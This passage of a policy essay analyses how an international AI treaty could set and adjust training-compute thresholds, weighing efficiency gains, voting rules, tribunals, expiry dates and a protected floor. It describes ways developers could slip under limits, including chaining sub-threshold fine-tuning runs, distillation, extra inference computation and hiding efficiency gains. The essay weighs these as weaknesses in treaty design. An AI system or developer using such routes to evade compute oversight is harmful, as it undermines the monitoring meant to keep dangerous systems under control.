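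Each side is right about a different stage. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, and inspectors can find a building that holds them. But the trained model is a file. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a small cluster can run a frontier model, so no inspector could prove that every copy was gone. An authority modelled on the IAEA might therefore control training but would have great difficulty recalling a model.

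The point about general-purpose technology also counts against a clause based on peaceful purposes. Uranium's enrichment level gives some evidence of its owner's intentions, but the same AI model may draft a company's letters and help someone design a weapon. This objection is weaker against a clause based on the amount of computation, which inspectors can estimate without knowing what the model is for.

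Afina and Lewis also wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of catastrophic risk from AI. That claim is harder to defend now than in 2023. According to MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The companies have not shown that a catastrophe is likely, but they had commercial reasons to say they could rule out this risk.

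### A limit that follows the danger has to fall

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If developers become three times more efficient each year, they will need a ninth as many in two years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. If they become six times more efficient each year, they will need about 2.8 × 10²⁴. The MIRI Technical Governance Team estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone can download. At the faster rate, a limit low enough to stop the dangerous system would also stop people from training new models on the scale of those two.

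| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

A fixed limit has the opposite fault. Suppose the authority sets it at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the dangerous amount. The safety margin disappears in about 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually, or 1.3 years if it rises sixfold. After that, a developer could train the dangerous system under the clause's protection. If the authority instead keeps lowering the limit to preserve the margin, the limit will reach 3 × 10²² operations, the size of the Nairobi hospital's hypothetical training run, in 5.3 years at the slower rate and 3.2 years at the faster one.

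Researchers disagree widely about how fast methods are improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a gain of two to six times a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale. They compared models of different sizes within families that shared the same training methods to see how much capability extra computation buys, then attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but one family implied fourfold and another twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

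MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. A commenter on the article's LessWrong version called that figure an overestimate, but thought the commonly cited threefold figure was too low. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, describes existing estimates as "incredibly uncertain". It suggests that better training data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms do.

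The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, because the final training run accounts for only part of the computation behind them. The sixtyfold estimate concerns how much computation a developer needs to match a capability level that someone has already reached, and learning from the leader's model can reduce that amount. Under a treaty, the computation needed for a dangerous model might therefore fall more slowly until someone had trained one, and faster afterwards.

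The best answer to the worry about a falling limit is that ordinary users benefit from better methods too. If the number of operations needed to train the hospital's software also fell by two-thirds each year, it would be only about 1.2 × 10²⁰ after five years. That is well below the lowered limit, so the hospital could do the same work as before.

This answer assumes that small and large projects gain equally, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that suggest otherwise. Most of the improvements the researchers tested gave small gains at every scale. Together these gains came to less than tenfold, about a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of computation. If most of the rest depends on large training runs, the hospital might gain little from the advances that forced the limit down.

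Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also explains that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if training runs had not kept growing. If a treaty stopped that growth, its limit might therefore need to fall more slowly than the table suggests.

The research restrictions in the MIRI draft and the book's treaty would help keep the limit steady, but they could also hurt small users. Article VIII of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* covers training methods for widely available or consumer hardware, the ones a small clinic could most easily afford. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects monitors to let larger runs use only methods that existed before the agreement. A treaty can let methods improve and keep lowering the limit, or it can freeze the methods and leave the limit alone, but ordinary users lose something either way.

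### Who decides when the limit moves?

Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to review the threshold at least once a year, and even every couple of months. A conference that met every five years, as the NPT's does, would be far too slow, because threefold annual gains compound to 243-fold in five years. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest regular meetings of an expert panel and want regulators to be able to act quickly. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's threshold without full approval from Parliament.

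The faster an authority can act, the more its members will care about who can stop it. Finke imagines a 33-party agreement among the NATO states and China. The main ways of settling a dispute would work very differently in such a group.

| Method | Who could block a lower limit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Each state judges for itself | No one, but any state could exempt itself | The treaty restrains nobody |
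| Consensus | Any one of the 33 | Deadlock |
| Two-thirds vote to change the annex | Any 12 together | A large bloc outvotes a rival |
| Independent tribunal | The judges, if a party complains | Slow rulings on technical questions |
| Expiry date, with renewal by consensus | No one during the term; any party at renewal | The whole agreement lapses |

If each state could judge for itself, as the United States claims it may under the WTO's security exception, a government could call any training run ordinary. Its rivals would expect this and act accordingly. Self-judgment does less harm when a state is deciding whether to leave a treaty, because open withdrawal gives the others notice. Finke proposes four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. The others may still reject the state's reasons, as many governments did when North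 Korea left the NPT.

If the parties decide by consensus, the outcome depends on what happens to the limit when they disagree. If the limit stays where it is, one state with a large AI industry can block any change until the limit no longer stops anything dangerous. If the limit falls on a timetable unless everyone agrees to halt it, a single cautious state can let it fall until it restricts ordinary uses. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia alone has blocked attempts to update the Wassenaar Arrangement's export lists, which members change by consensus. An AI authority would need to update its annex much more often.

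A two-thirds rule would need 22 votes, so NATO's 32 members could lower the limit over China's objection, and China would be unlikely to sign. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by giving the United States and China a veto each, but neither veto would protect a hospital in Kenya. Negotiators could instead require two majorities, one among states with frontier developers and one among the rest. This would make changes harder, but it would give states that only use AI some power to resist them.

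An independent tribunal could protect a state that had no allies. Judges would struggle to decide whether 3 × 10²³ operations are dangerous, but they could check whether the authority had published its evidence, followed the required steps and considered a narrower measure. If the computation needed for a dangerous system fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of five during an 18-month case. The authority's order would therefore have to stay in force while the judges worked, and a company with a good case might go bankrupt before it won. The Security Council could also override a ruling, as it overrode Iran's reliance on Article IV.

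An expiry date gives each party a way out without requiring it to prove anything. Finke wants the parties to agree on the terms for resuming development, because an organisation acting alone might choose terms that were too lax or too strict. He also notes that developers who expect the agreement to end can use its last years to prepare for a rapid expansion, and that everyone with an interest in the decision knows when to lobby. It may be better to attach an expiry date to each tightening of the limit. If governments then failed to agree, the old limit would return and the rest of the treaty would stay in force.

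### Protected work that approaches the limit

Even if the threshold were right, a developer might reach dangerous capabilities through work that the clause protected, such as fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular task. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* counts fine-tuning as training, and *Article IV* bans any single fine-tuning run above 10²³ operations. But the definition does not add together successive runs on the same model. A developer could do a hundred runs of just under 10²² operations each, none of which needed approval, and reach a total of about 10²⁴.

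The MIRI Technical Governance Team calculates that the 16 H100 chips allowed outside monitored facilities would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. Drafters could keep small runs from adding up to a large one by counting all the training that a model and its earlier versions had received. But developers would then have to keep records of small runs and show them to inspectors on request, which the free zone was supposed to spare them.

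Distillation raises a similar problem. A school might distil a large model into a small one that marks homework cheaply on its own computers. The small model's training run may be far below the threshold even though the model has inherited abilities from one far above it. There is little dangerous ability to inherit as long as no dangerous model exists, but if one did, its owner could distil its skills into many small models that the clause would protect. The treaty could refuse protection to models distilled from unlawful ones, but inspectors would have trouble proving where a model's training text came from.

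The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can also improve a model's capabilities after training by running it for longer. A "reasoning" model, for example, may write pages of intermediate work before it answers. The draft treaties' training limits do not count this computation.

Even a small cluster can generate a lot of text. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per parameter for each word fragment it produces. At full speed, 16 H100 chips running a model with 100 billion parameters could in theory produce nearly 50 billion fragments in a week. Even at a tenth of that speed, the output would fill tens of thousands of novels.

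The computation needed to run AI models at a given level of capability is also falling. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year, not counting improvements in chips. If that continued, in two years 16 chips could do what takes about 160 now. Tadepalli pools this estimate with three based on training and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

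Barnett's partial reply is that dangerous amounts of this extra running might be possible only on large clusters, which the authority would already monitor. If the authority had to go further, it could look for prohibited work, such as weapons design, or check that chips ran only approved models. Checking models would usually intrude less on ordinary users. Inspectors looking for prohibited work might have to read a pharmacist's questions about poisons, but to check for an approved model they would need to know only which model had answered.

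### How each side's fears could come true

Barnett's paper includes steps by which an AI authority's control could spread. As training becomes cheaper, the authority lowers the threshold and has to monitor smaller clusters. If developers learn to train one model across many sites, internet providers may have to watch for suspicious traffic. If someone trains a dangerous model, the authority must also supervise how people run models. Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It* would let the authority slow chips down or restrict their memory to help distinguish permitted use from training. Each step makes sense once the previous one has failed, so controls could reach ordinary users without anyone acting in bad faith.

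Barnett draws a different lesson from the same steps. He argues for acting early, before dangerous models exist and while monitoring can concentrate on large data centres. He thinks controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a dangerous model could be trained on a single consumer graphics chip. In that case, the authority would fail to control everyone, though it might burden a great many people first.

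Those who fear a strong clause can point to Iraq, where inspectors missed a bomb programme. An AI authority that could inspect only large clusters might miss a model trained across many small ones. Its members could respond with something like the Additional Protocol, but the state most in need of inspection might refuse to sign.

After Iraq, governments had time to improve the rules. If MIRI's researchers are right about superintelligence, there might be no second chance, and a clause that delayed the authority by a year could be disastrous. If Afina and Lewis are right that such risks remain hypothetical, a weak clause would give an international body open-ended power over a general-purpose technology for little benefit. They would disagree with MIRI's researchers about the wording mainly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how suddenly it would happen.

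### What a workable combination would cost

A treaty could address much of both fears by setting a floor as well as a limit. Suppose the floor were 10²¹ operations, and the authority could not lower it without a formal amendment. Anyone training below it would have lasting protection. Between the floor and the limit, training would be allowed unless the authority proved it dangerous. Above the limit, developers would have to prove that their work was safe.

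The authority could then lower the limit only as far as measurements justified. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting a threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than earlier ones needed. For example, suppose the limit starts at 10²⁴ operations, and a model trained with 2.5 × 10²³ later matches the best scores that were achievable with 10²⁴ at the start. The authority could cut the limit by at most a factor of four. A tribunal could check the scores and the arithmetic without deciding how dangerous AI is.

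This rule would give developers a reason to hide their efficiency gains, because publishing them would lower the limit. The rule would also depend on good tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open which tests to use and recommend a substantial safety margin until testing improves. A larger margin would make the authority less likely to be caught by surprise, but it would put more ordinary projects above the limit.

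For emergencies, the treaty could expressly allow the authority to inspect smaller clusters or lower the limit immediately for 90 days. Its emergency order would then lapse unless both groups of states approved it, and the authority could not renew it on the same evidence. A tribunal would have to rule within the 90 days, and the authority would compensate users if it lost the case. This would avoid the delay that the word "expressly" causes in the illustrative clause. But innocent users would face up to three months of intrusion, and an authority worried about compensation might hesitate when it should act.

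As training becomes more efficient, developers could eventually build dangerous systems below the floor. If a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, it would take 10²¹ in about ten and a half years if efficiency improved threefold a year, but in less than three years if it improved sixtyfold. The treaty could let emergency orders apply below the floor, but then small users would lose their protection when the authority most wanted to override it. Governments that accept MIRI's view of the danger would probably want the authority to have that power, while those that see the danger as remote would have good reason to refuse it.
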